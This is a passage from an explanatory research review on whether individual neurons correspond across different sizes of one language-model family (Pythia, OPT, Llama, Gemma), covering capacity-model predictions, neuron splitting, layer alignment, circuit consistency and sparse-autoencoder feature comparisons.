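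In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average for matched neurons rose with model size, while the average for unmatched neurons stayed low and was near zero in Pythia. The team found a similar split in Pythia when they measured the kurtosis of each neuron's input to the nonlinearity, which depends on what the neuron responds to rather than what it affects.

For image models, the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activate a neuron most and asked whether one visual feature explained them. The share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

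The agreement between these measures is good evidence that matched and unmatched neurons become more different, but each measure can be wrong about individual neurons. Vocabulary kurtosis measures whether a neuron's effect is concentrated on a small set of words, not whether those words are related. A neuron that affects the names of months and an equal number of unrelated programming keywords scores as high as one that affects the same total number of closely related words. A neuron that works through later layers may score near zero even if, like the entropy neurons, it has a single clear function.

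The averages could also be unrepresentative of typical neurons. In the worked example, the average isolation of matched features doubles from about 230 in the small model to 460 in the large one, but the median is about 7 in both. Each feature becomes cleaner as the model grows, but newly matched features enter just above the threshold and keep the median the same. The predicted rise in the average comes from a few extremely clean neurons. Kurtosis is also sensitive to extremes, so the rising averages in real models could come from a small minority of neurons. Comparing medians would show whether the typical matched neuron also becomes more selective.

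### A shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, their matched neurons should cover more specialised subjects. Dravid and colleagues tested this by collecting the 20 Pile passages that most activated each matched neuron in Pythia and sorting the passages into five types of text. They divided each type's share of these passages by its share of all tokens, so a value of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

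As the models grew, code and mathematics became increasingly overrepresented among the matched neurons, while general prose and conversation declined. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift towards code and mathematics. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no similar shift, so it isn't just a general change in what neurons respond to. More exposure to specialised text can't explain the shift in Pythia either, because models of all sizes were trained on the same data.

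The categories are rough. "Mathematics" is a single collection of computer-generated exercises, and "code" includes only GitHub. Mathematical papers and programming questions from Stack Exchange both count as scientific text. Rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern, since conversation is almost as rare in the sample as mathematics, yet its share of the top passages fell, possibly because conversation relies mostly on common words and grammar, which small models already represent well, while code and exercises have features of their own. The theory allows for this because it ranks individual features by importance rather than types of text by frequency.

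Huang and colleagues propose that in a small model, training on common tasks overwrites what the model has just learned about a rare one before the next example arrives. A larger model retains more of it and can build on it. To test this, they inserted the same number of task examples at longer or shorter intervals, and models learned the task less well when the intervals were longer. They also looked at first-layer neurons involved in the comparison task. In a 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text often happened to push these neurons' weights along the same direction as the task did, while in a 1-billion-parameter model the two directions were almost unrelated.

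According to Huang and colleagues, a small model may never learn a rare feature properly, while Dravid and colleagues suggest it may represent the feature but spread it over many neurons. Training a simple classifier on all the neurons in a layer could help distinguish these cases. If the classifier can detect JavaScript in a small Pythia model much better than any single neuron can, the layer contains the information but has no neuron dedicated to it.

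## Matching a small model with a larger one

Searches of papers, web pages and forum posts found no published count of neurons matched between two sizes of one language-model family, though one may exist in theses or code repositories, which the searches didn't cover. Dravid and colleagues pair only models of similar size, while Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues compare models of a single size trained from different random seeds. For now, one can only predict the number of matches from same-size counts and check the prediction's assumptions against studies that compare model sizes in other ways.

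### What the capacity model predicts

In the capacity model, a feature produces a match only if both models isolate it well enough. For models $A$ and $B$, Dravid and colleagues write the number of matches as

$$M(A,B)=\#\{\,r:\ \min(s_r^A,\,s_r^B)\ge\tau\,\}$$

where $s_r$ is the isolation of the feature at rank $r$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. They apply this formula to models of similar size, but it works for unequal sizes too. In their model, every isolated feature becomes cleaner as the number of neurons grows, so the larger model isolates everything the smaller one does. The smaller model therefore sets the limit, and its count with the larger model should equal its count with another seed of its own size.

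Two seeds of Pythia-70M have 1,535 matched neurons, so Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M should also have about 1,535. That is 12.5% of the small model's neurons but only 1.6% of the large one's. This estimate is inferred from the theory, not measured. It also implies that about 70% of the 5,178 neurons matched between two seeds of Pythia-410M have no match in Pythia-70M.

The prediction is higher if a match depends on correlation instead of isolation. If both neurons have an isolation of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and raising the isolation of the larger model's neuron to 9 increases the correlation to 0.67. With that isolation of 9 in the larger model, a feature that falls short of the isolation threshold in the small model could still reach a correlation of 0.5, as long as its isolation there is at least 0.38. If its isolation in the small model is below one-third, the correlation stays below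 0.5 even when the larger model's neuron is perfectly clean.

The size of this effect follows from the isolation formula. Let $x=(r/r_0)^{\beta}$, where $r_0$ is the last rank that the small model isolates at all, and let the larger model have $g$ times as many neurons. The correlation for the feature at rank $r$ is then roughly

$$\sqrt{(1-x)(1-x/g)}$$

For two models of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.5 at $x=0.5$. For 70M and 410M, $g$ is 8 and the correlation falls to 0.5 at $x\approx0.73$. With the exponent of 0.68 measured for Pythia, the number of features with a correlation above 0.5 is about 1.29 times the same-size count, or 1,980. The table gives both predictions for each smaller Pythia model matched with the 410M model.

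| Small model | Matches if both must isolate the feature | Share of small model | Share of 410M | Matches if a correlation of 0.5 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 517 | 16.8% | 0.5% | 680 |
| 31M | 778 | 12.7% | 0.8% | 1,010 |
| 70M | 1,535 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1,980 |
| 160M | 3,156 | 8.6% | 3.2% | 3,840 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour matching applies neither threshold, so the real counts could fall outside these ranges. The theory also predicts which neurons match. Nearly all neurons in the 70M model that have a partner in another 70M seed should also have one in the 410M model. A researcher could test this even if the predicted total is wrong.

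### When one neuron becomes several

The closest comparison of neurons across Pythia sizes used labels instead of correlations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 labelled features, such as "this text is in French", in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained simple classifiers called sparse probes, which read at most $k$ neurons, and lowered $k$ from 256 to 1. If a probe that reads one neuron works about as well as a probe that reads many, the feature more or less has its own neuron.

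On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as the models grew, while there was little change for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

The paper attributes this last result to neuron splitting. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. If each of these three neurons covers a third of the capitalised tokens, each has a correlation of about 0.58 with the small model's neuron. Mutual matching would usually accept only the one that correlates best. The excess-correlation rule would accept none of them if the baseline were 0.25.

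Splitting therefore needn't lower the mutual count, but it makes a match less useful. If the small neuron's partner is the abbreviation neuron, the label "capital letters" would be wrong for two-thirds of the tokens it covers.

One can detect a split by predicting the activation of the small model's neuron from several of the large model's neurons at once. In the example, the sum of the three has a correlation of 1 with the broad neuron. Adding predictors always improves the fit somewhat, so the same procedure needs to be run on a rotated copy of the large model as a baseline. Precision and recall also help detect a split. If the broad neuron's firing is the label, the abbreviation neuron has a precision of 100%, because it fires only on capitals, and a recall of 33%, because it misses the other two kinds.

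Several neurons in a small model can also correspond to a single neuron in a larger one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes three early neurons in Pythia-1B that all respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. None of them identifies the phrase reliably alone, but their sum separates it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. A larger model might have a single neuron for such a phrase. Suppose a feature accounts for a tenth of the variance in each of ten small-model neurons, and the rest of their activity is unrelated. A larger-model neuron that tracked only this feature would have a correlation of just 0.32 with each of the ten, but 0.73 with their sum.

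The capacity model allows for merging, since it predicts that features spread over many neurons in a small model become isolated in a larger one. But mutual matching sets no minimum correlation, so it could pair the neuron that isolates a feature in the larger model with one of the many neurons that share it in the small model. Many such pairs would push the number of matches above the prediction.

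Splits and merges can look alike, because in both cases a group of neurons predicts one neuron better than any single member does. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the neurons in the group fire on the same tokens. They do when a model spreads one feature over several mixed neurons, but after a split into separate cases, only one of the narrow neurons fires on each token.

### Neurons that larger models drop

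The prediction also assumes that any feature with its own neuron in a smaller model has one in a larger model too. Position neurons are a counterexample. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found neurons in models from the OPT family whose activation goes up and down with a token's position in the text. These oscillating neurons were the most common kind of position neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. Two small models could therefore share neurons that neither shares with a large one. Pythia encodes position differently from OPT, so larger Pythia models may not lose these neurons, but the simple text features in the probing study suggest that other features could lose their single neurons.

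A larger model can also have a neuron for the same feature but depend on it less. When Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues switched off one French neuron in the 70M model, the model's loss on French passages rose by 8% on average. Switching off one neuron in the 6.9B model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that serve much of the same function. Two French neurons could therefore have closely matching activations even though switching off one affects its model's loss far more.

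Probing could provide a lower limit for some correlations between sizes. If two neurons have correlations of $c$ and $c'$ with the same label on the same tokens, their correlation with each other must be at least

$$cc'-\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-c'^2)}$$

When both correlations are 0.9, the two neurons must have a correlation of at least 0.62. When both are 0.7, the two neurons could be uncorrelated. The published probing results report F1 scores instead of these correlations, and the language probes used activations averaged over whole passages. Anyone with the labelled text could calculate the correlations directly.

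### Which layers correspond

Pythia-70M has six layers and Pythia-410M has 24, so it isn't obvious where a neuron's partner should be. One option is absolute depth, which pairs layer 3 with layer 3. Another is relative depth, $\ell/(L-1)$, where $\ell$ is the layer number counted from 0 and $L$ is the number of layers. One could also count back from the output. The three rules disagree about most layers:

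| Layer in 70M | Absolute depth in 410M | Relative depth in 410M | Counting from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 13.8 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 18.4 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 23 |

Matching layers by absolute depth makes most sense near the input. In Pythia models of every size, the attention and feed-forward blocks within each layer run in parallel, so neurons in layer 0 depend only on the current token. Neurons can first respond to earlier tokens in layer 1, though a larger model has more layers in which to do this later. Near the output, it makes more sense to count layers back from the last one, at least for neurons that act directly on the final predictions. Relative depth matches the two models' first layers and their last layers, and spaces the other layers evenly between them.

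Evidence from other components suggests that none of these rules will be exact. Trott found that attention heads that attend to the previous token usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4 of Pythia-14M, depending on the seed. Across four Pythia sizes, the heads' positions had little in common except some tendency to be in the middle layers. A component whose layer varies between seeds is unlikely to have a fixed layer in a larger model.

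Matching by relative depth can also fail badly for a particular kind of neuron. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons associated with a model repeating itself were mainly in the last layer in Gemma-7B, but not in Gemma-2B. Switching them off did less to prevent repetition in the larger model. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between Pythia and OPT, and the distribution of these neurons over relative depth also varied with model size, with a concentration in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B.

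Another approach is to learn which layers correspond. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does this for pairs such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, using relative depth as a baseline. In a many-to-many map, one layer in a small model can correspond to several in a larger one. This assumption seems more realistic when a model with four times as many layers can spread one computation over several.

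Neuron matching doesn't require choosing a rule for pairing layers in advance, because every pair of layers can be compared. Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M have about 1.2 billion pairs of neurons across all 144 pairs of layers. An A100 chip at full speed could calculate their correlations on 10 million tokens in about 75 seconds. The partners' layers would then provide a check on the matches, as they did between seeds. If the partners of neurons in layer 3 of the small model clustered near layer 14 of the large one, that would support pairing layers by relative depth.

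### The same algorithm with different parts

Research on circuits gives more reason to expect similarity across sizes, though not necessarily at the level of neurons. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia models perform four simple tasks. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to predict "Mary" as the recipient. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the team searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

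The 70M model didn't learn the task about John and Mary, but the larger models solved it in similar steps. Some attention heads detect that John's name has occurred twice, and others use this to direct attention away from John. Further heads then copy Mary's name or make John's less likely. Tigges and colleagues found that the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the relevant effect at each step, and more than 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. However, Pythia-160M didn't use one type of head that larger models used to detect the repeated name.

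The parts of a circuit can change even when its algorithm doesn't. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in sequences such as days of the week, became less active in this role late in training, while a head six layers later became more active in it. The model's performance stayed stable. If the heads that perform a function can change within one training run, parts that don't match could easily perform the same function in two models of different sizes.

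Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of components of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But there were at most six model sizes, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the task about comparing years, 0.9, does. The growth could mean that larger models divide a task among more specialised parts, much as neurons might split, but some growth would be unsurprising because larger models have more components available.

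These circuits consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so they don't show whether the neurons inside the blocks correspond. Evidence about neurons for particular kinds of facts is less encouraging. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that matter for one type of fact, such as who a person's mother is. It found them in both a 7B and a 13B model, but which types of fact shared neurons differed greatly between the two. A neuron that serves two types of fact in the smaller model might therefore match two neurons in the larger one, or none.

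*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested whether a circuit found in one model can identify the important components of another. Transfer worked best within the Llama-3 family, especially when the models were closer in size. Results for Qwen-2.5 were weaker, though two of the methods stayed above a random baseline. Mapping a circuit from a larger model to a smaller one was often easier than the reverse. The capacity model would predict this if it applied to circuits, because a larger model should contain counterparts for what the smaller one isolates, but also much that the smaller one lacks.

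### Moving neurons from one model to another

If neurons correspond across sizes, it might be possible to copy them from a large model into a small one. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to move weights from Llama-2-13B-Chat to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The larger model has 40 layers with 13,824 neurons each, while the smaller has 32 layers with 11,008 each. They selected layers and neurons from the larger model, reduced their weights to the smaller model's dimensions and added the results to its existing weights.

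Without further adjustment, the transfer damaged the smaller model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7B model originally scored 44.2 and the 13B model 52.9. After the transfer, the 7B model scored 38.5 with the best method. With the simpler methods it scored 23 or less, no better than guessing among four answers, and in several cases it scored zero.

Tan and colleagues then trained a small network to translate the weights, using fewer than 100 examples for each task. The results improved, but mostly by very little:

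| Test | 7B model before | 7B model after | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 44.20 | 44.40 | 52.90 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 16.07 | 20.47 | 20.55 |
| HumanEval (code) | 14.05 | 14.63 | 18.75 |
| MBPP (code) | 17.80 | 18.20 | 19.20 |

Only the gain in mathematics is substantial. The gains on the two code tests amount to about one more problem solved out of 164 and two more out of 500. The average gain is 1.4 points, but the paper gives 1.86 because it divides the total gain by three instead of four. Finding the best version also took repeated experiments, so some of the improvement may be luck.

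Using a more capable source model didn't help. WizardCoder-13B-Python scores 56.7 on HumanEval, but the 7B model scored only 14.0 after receiving weights from it. If the transferred neurons had kept their function, the source model's coding ability would probably have made some difference.

This is still weak evidence against matching neurons. A neuron's weights are specific to the coordinates of its own model's hidden state, which has 5,120 entries in the 13B model and 4,096 in the 7B one, so two neurons can have identical activations but completely different weights. The team also chose neurons by their estimated importance to a task, without checking that the neurons whose weights they changed had similar activations. A fairer test would transfer the weights of matched neurons only, translating them through a map between the two hidden states.

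Tan and colleagues also compared the models' layers using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. The average was 0.69 for the up-projection, which helps determine each neuron's activation, and 0.45 for the down-projection, which produces the block's output. This difference would fit with the models having neurons that respond to similar text but have different effects. But the averages seem to cover every pair of layers, even the first layer of one model with the last of the other, so they probably understate the similarity between corresponding layers. The score also compares whole layers, so it can be high even when no individual neurons match.

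*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) uses the larger model's layer outputs to guide the training of the smaller one, instead of transferring weights. It outperformed the weight-based methods on four benchmarks with Llama 2 models. Activations therefore seem to be a better basis than weights for comparing models of different sizes, which is also the premise of neuron matching.

### An experiment that would settle the count

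The ten released seeds at each Pythia size from 14M to 410M are enough to measure the count directly. A convincing experiment would need five things:

1. **Several seeds at each size.** Match every small model with every large one, and match the seeds of each size with each other. Ten seeds give 100 pairs for each combination of two sizes and 45 for each single size. The two models in a pair should always have different data orders, because a shared order might make a cross-size pair more alike than two seeds of one size. The two unusual 410M runs need separate results.
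2. **Results in both directions.** Report the mutual matches as a share of each model's neurons. Also report each neuron's best partner in the other model, which would reveal large-model neurons that share one small-model partner.
3. **The correlations themselves.** Publish the correlation of every matched pair and the number above 0.5.
4. **A background count for each combination of sizes.** Repeat the matching with shuffled positions and with untrained models.
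5. **The same-size count as a ceiling.** Divide the number of cross-size matches by the number that the small model has with another seed of its own size, using the same text and matching rule.

For example, 1,200 matches between Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M would be only 9.8% of the small model's neurons, but 78% of the number it shares with a copy trained from another seed. The second percentage could also be somewhat above 100%, because cleaner neurons in the larger model can raise correlations.

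A low ratio would need a follow-up test. If small groups of large-model neurons predict the unmatched small-model neurons well, the larger model has probably split each of those neurons into several. If the groups also predict them poorly, the larger model may have dropped those features or spread them over many neurons.

The 14M, 31M and 70M models differ only in width, so comparing them would help separate the effects of width and depth. If the ratio stayed near 100% among these three but fell between the 70M model and the 160M model, which has twice as many layers, depth would be a likely cause. But the 160M model is also wider, so this comparison couldn't rule out width.

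Calculating the correlations for all combinations of sizes and seeds on 10 million tokens would take one A100 chip about 20 hours at full speed. Running the models and repeating the calculations for the background counts would take additional time, but a small research group could run the whole experiment.

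## Is there correspondence beyond the small universal set

By a strict criterion, only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across seeds of the same model. Two models from one family might still have much more in common. The case for expecting this rests on three premises:

1. The models learn largely the same features, because they learn from the same data.
2. Many of those features have a neuron of their own.
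3. Correlating activations on ordinary text can find those neurons.

The argument needs all three. Superposition, for example, can keep two models that share every feature from having matching neurons.

### Do two sizes learn the same features?

Researchers often study this with sparse autoencoders, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to compare with anything. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from inside a model into a longer list $\mathbf{f}$, then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from that list:

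$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}'\mathbf{f}$$

Training reduces the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ while keeping most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ at zero on any one token. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature, and the corresponding column of $\mathbf{W}'$ gives that feature's direction in the model. In the two comparisons of model sizes below, $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, not the list of feed-forward activations, so a feature that two models share by this test needn't have its own neuron in either.

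In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, using autoencoders with 32,768 features each. They ran both models on 30,000 tokens of web text and paired each feature in the smaller model with the most correlated feature in the larger one. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to spaces, line breaks, punctuation or padding, pairs that shared none of their five strongest tokens, and features that shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

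Lan and colleagues also tested whether these paired features are arranged the same way in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, reduces each model's feature directions to their main dimensions, then finds the axes along which the paired features are most correlated. The score is the average of these correlations. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and recomputed the score. The table shows the results for groups of related features in layer 3 of the 70M model and layer 5 of the 160M model.

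| Subject of the features | Number of features | Score, paired by correlation | Score, paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Features that fire together in the two models also tend to have similar relations to other features. The middle layers of the two models were the most alike.

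Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, found the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They matched features one to one by repeatedly taking the most correlated unmatched pair. The SVCCA score peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, while random pairings scored between 0.005 and 0.034. When several features could share a partner, the peak fell to 0.69. The score reached only 0.22 on a stricter measure of whether features that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. The broad arrangement of features seems to carry over better than the detailed distances. Google also trained both Gemma models to imitate a larger model's predictions, which may make them more alike than two sizes of Pythia.

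None of these scores measures the share of features that two models have in common. The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but not how many pairs are correct. With only 30,000 tokens, some pairs of rarely firing features could match by coincidence. The filter for shared tokens wouldn't catch them, because both features fire most strongly on the same token. Lan and colleagues report, however, that their results didn't change drastically with other text or other sample sizes.

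Differences between autoencoders limit how much correspondence they can reveal between models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same model, Llama 3 8B, from different seeds. Only 30% of the features appeared in both, though the fraction was higher for smaller models and for smaller autoencoders. A feature that seems to have no match in another model may therefore exist in that model but be missing from its autoencoder. The features found also depend on dictionary size. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reviews evidence that features split as the dictionary grows and that specific features can absorb general ones, so there may be no single correct list of features to compare.

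Earlier work found that frequently firing features recur more consistently across autoencoder runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this finding as its baseline and predicts stability from six statistics that don't depend on a model's width, so a classifier fitted on one model can also make predictions about larger models in the same family. The properties that make a feature easy to recover may therefore be similar across model sizes.

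In a small experiment, an independent researcher compared whole hidden states, without autoencoders, in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The measure was centred kernel alignment, corrected for a bias that inflates the score. Llama-3.2-1B and 3B scored 0.61 on average across layer pairs, while four pairs of models from different families averaged between 0.05 and 0.11. Using a linear map between the two Llama models, fitted on general text, a sports news classifier trained on one model reached 97% accuracy on the other, compared with 98.6% for a classifier trained directly on the second model.

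The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs is large, but the Llama result is an unusually favourable case. Meta made both Llama models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Pythia's sizes don't derive from a shared model. The highest score, 0.91, was between the two models' first layers, where the shared tokenizer matters most. The measure also compares whole layers, so it can't show whether single neurons match.

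The models in a family probably do share many features, then, especially common ones. No one has measured the proportion.

### Do features have their own neurons?

The oldest evidence comes from image classifiers. When Li and colleagues paired each unit in one network with its best match in another, the correlations fell gradually from near 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Matching by mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, gave similar results and found seven of the same eight best pairs in the first layer. The weak correlations therefore weren't just due to nonlinear relationships between the units.

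Li and colleagues then looked for larger matches. They predicted each unit from a few units in the other network, using a method (LASSO) that penalises additional predictors, and they also clustered the units to match groups with groups. They concluded that networks share small subspaces without sharing the individual units that span them. For example, suppose one network has two uncorrelated units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, with equal variance, and another network has

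$$v_1=\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v_2=\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2}$$

In two networks with two units each, no unit correlates above 0.71 with any unit in the other network, but the two units in either network together predict both units in the other exactly. Li and colleagues describe the networks they studied as partly local, with one unit per feature, and partly distributed over several units. Dravid and colleagues warn that neuron matching can miss shared computation, citing later work on subspaces by Wang and colleagues (2018).

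Superposition makes this problem worse. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* shows how much correlation it can remove. If one neuron mixes $n$ equally strong, unrelated features, another mixes $n'$, and they have $m$ features in common, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt{n\,n'}}$$

A neuron that represents one feature has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that mixes this feature with two others. If one model's neurons group features as (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and another's group them as (2, 3), (4, 5), (6, 7) and so on, no correlation between their neurons exceeds 0.5, even though the models represent the same features.

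The paper also describes pairs of small networks trained to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. In the largest pair, both networks represented nearly all the features but combined them differently. When neurons were compared by how they weighted the shared features, almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. Replacing the neurons with sparse-autoencoder features raised the soft matching score sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for the pair with 8, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common. Autoencoders with random weights served as a control for the effect of comparing longer, sparser lists of features. Comparing image classifiers trained from different seeds through autoencoders also made their deeper layers look more alike. Two models can therefore share features even when their individual neurons don't correspond.

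Theory also supports matching single neurons, but only under strict conditions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study identifiability, which is whether a training task determines how a network must represent the variables behind its data. They prove that if a network trained to classify inputs has enough neurons, the best solution represents the relevant variables up to a linear transformation. Two such networks could still have completely different neurons. Each neuron is guaranteed to represent exactly one variable only under stricter conditions: as many neurons as variables, no negative values in either, and a preference for low activity. Two networks would then differ only in the order and scale of their neurons, so correlation would match all of them.

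In simulations with five variables, the average correlation between neurons and variables was 0.994 when training penalised large weights, and 0.829 when it didn't. Moderate violations of some other conditions had little effect, but when the variables were negative as often as positive, the average fell to 0.049. Language models presumably also violate the condition that there be enough neurons, since they seem to have more features than neurons. With too few neurons for the task, the best solution generally isn't linear in the variables. If the variables are sparse, a network can instead store many of them in a compressed form from which a sparse autoencoder could recover them. That would support the idea that models share features, but not that they share individual neurons.

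The theory suggests that a neuron which cleanly represents one variable should have a closer match in another model. Zhou and Klindt tested this by giving each neuron an automated interpretability score, based on how well the similarity between inputs predicts which ones activate it. They compared this score with the neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other model. The relationship was positive for all 12 ordered pairs of four image models, and positive but weaker among GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama.

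The language test is narrow. It used only neurons from the last block and presented the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia one at a time. A neuron that responds to French text or to the second half of a quotation can't show that response on isolated words. The interpretability scores also relied on word similarities from GPT-2, one of the models tested. And the three models come from different families, so the result doesn't show how strong the relationship is between two sizes of one model. The result does support a link between how clean a neuron is and how well it matches a neuron in another model, which fits with the large share of universal neurons that people can interpret, but it doesn't show that most features have clean neurons.

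### What a middling correlation means

Correlation is a matter of degree, although counting matches treats correspondence as a yes-or-no property. In the signal-and-interference formula of Dravid and colleagues, correlation rises smoothly as a feature accounts for more of each neuron's variance. Whether two neurons count as the same also depends on how finely we categorize what they respond to. Dravid and colleagues note that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. If both animals are equally common, its correlation with a cat neuron in another model is about 0.71, so the pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75.

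A correlation of around 0.5 could also come from the text alone. If two neurons each fire on half the occurrences of a word, in unrelated contexts, their correlation is about 0.5 only because they respond to the same word.

Broader statistics can have the same effect. If token frequency accounts for 40% of the variance in each of two neurons, and both respond to it in the same direction, it contributes 0.4 to their correlation. The rotated baseline should remove much of this agreement, because blends of neurons would follow token frequency too. It removes less of the agreement on a single word, so controlling for that requires the within-token shuffle.

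The autoencoder studies give some reason to take this seriously. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Removing pairs that responded to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens raised the scores significantly. In the Gemma comparison, the average correlation was highest, at 0.70, between layer 22 of the small model and layer 39 of the large one, but layer 39 had low SVCCA scores, averaging 0.37. Features near the output can evidently fire on the same tokens without being arranged the same way in both models.

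Lan and colleagues tried to rule out the text as the source of the similarity. They trained autoencoders on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, keeping only its trained input embeddings, and compared them with autoencoders for the trained model. The filters kept only about 1% of the pairs, and the similarity scores were very low. This suggests that the similarity between trained models depends on what they learned. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the autoencoders in this test had seen far less text than those in the main comparison. In other experiments, the filters kept only 2 to 4% of pairs for autoencoders with so little training, instead of 20 to 30%. Two trained models may also agree because both have learned which words are common and which ones occur together, and a comparison with an untrained model can't detect that.

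Correlation on ordinary text is therefore good at finding neurons dedicated to the same feature in both models. It is much less informative about neurons with intermediate correlations.

### A shared core or a continuum?

The low counts have two plausible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The first is that a small set of neurons recurs because those neurons isolate important features, while the others mix features in ways specific to each model. Dravid and colleagues mostly describe their results this way. The second is that correspondence between neurons varies continuously, and the universal set is just the neurons above an arbitrary threshold.

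| Measurement | Small shared set | Continuum |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of neurons' best correlations | Two groups with few neurons in between | A smooth decline |
| Effect of moving the threshold | Little change within the gap | Steady change in the count |
| Selectivity and weight size as correlation rises | A jump at the edge of the set | Gradual change |
| Best correlation with another seed, compared with a larger model | Agree mainly on which neurons belong to the set | Agree across the whole range |

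When Paulo and Belrose matched features between two autoencoders, the similarities formed two distinct groups, one of features with close counterparts and one of "orphans" with none. The available evidence suggests that similarity between neurons varies more gradually. In GPT2-small, the share of universal neurons rose steadily to about 11% as Nandan and colleagues lowered their threshold. Li and colleagues also saw a gradual decline in image models.

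Random mixing of features in the other neurons can't explain this slope by itself. Suppose each model has 12,288 neurons, as Pythia-70M does, and every neuron mixes 10 equally strong features chosen at random from 10,000. Almost every neuron's best partner would then share only one or two of its features, for a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2. Getting many neurons with correlations near 0.6 requires something less random.

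Competition between features leaves some features only partly isolated, which explains some of these neurons but probably not all of them. In the theory of Dravid and colleagues, the number of neurons with a correlation above $c$ is proportional to $(1-c)^{1/\beta}$. With the exponent of 0.68 measured for Pythia and a baseline of 0.25, lowering the excess threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 should multiply the count by about 1.8. In GPT2-small it multiplied the count by 4.7. This is only a rough test, because a baseline of about 0.38 would remove the discrepancy and GPT-2 may have a different exponent. If the discrepancy is real, the additional neurons could come from related features that both models mix in similar ways, near-duplicates, or agreement about individual tokens.

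The continuum therefore seems to better describe roughly the best-matched tenth of neurons, where the count depends heavily on the threshold. The neurons added by lowering the threshold may not all share a function, however. For the remaining 90%, the published proportions can't distinguish weak correspondence from model-specific mixtures. Both readings also consider only single neurons, and a neuron with no good partner could still belong to a small group that has a close counterpart in the other model.

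One could choose between the readings for two sizes of Pythia by plotting the excess correlation of every neuron in the smaller model, first with another seed and then with the larger model, and repeating both plots after the within-token shuffle. If neurons in the middle of the distribution kept nearly all their correlation after the shuffle, shared token statistics could explain most of the apparent continuum. If they lost most of it, neurons in the two models would also respond similarly to context, which would be a good reason to look for correspondence well below the usual threshold.
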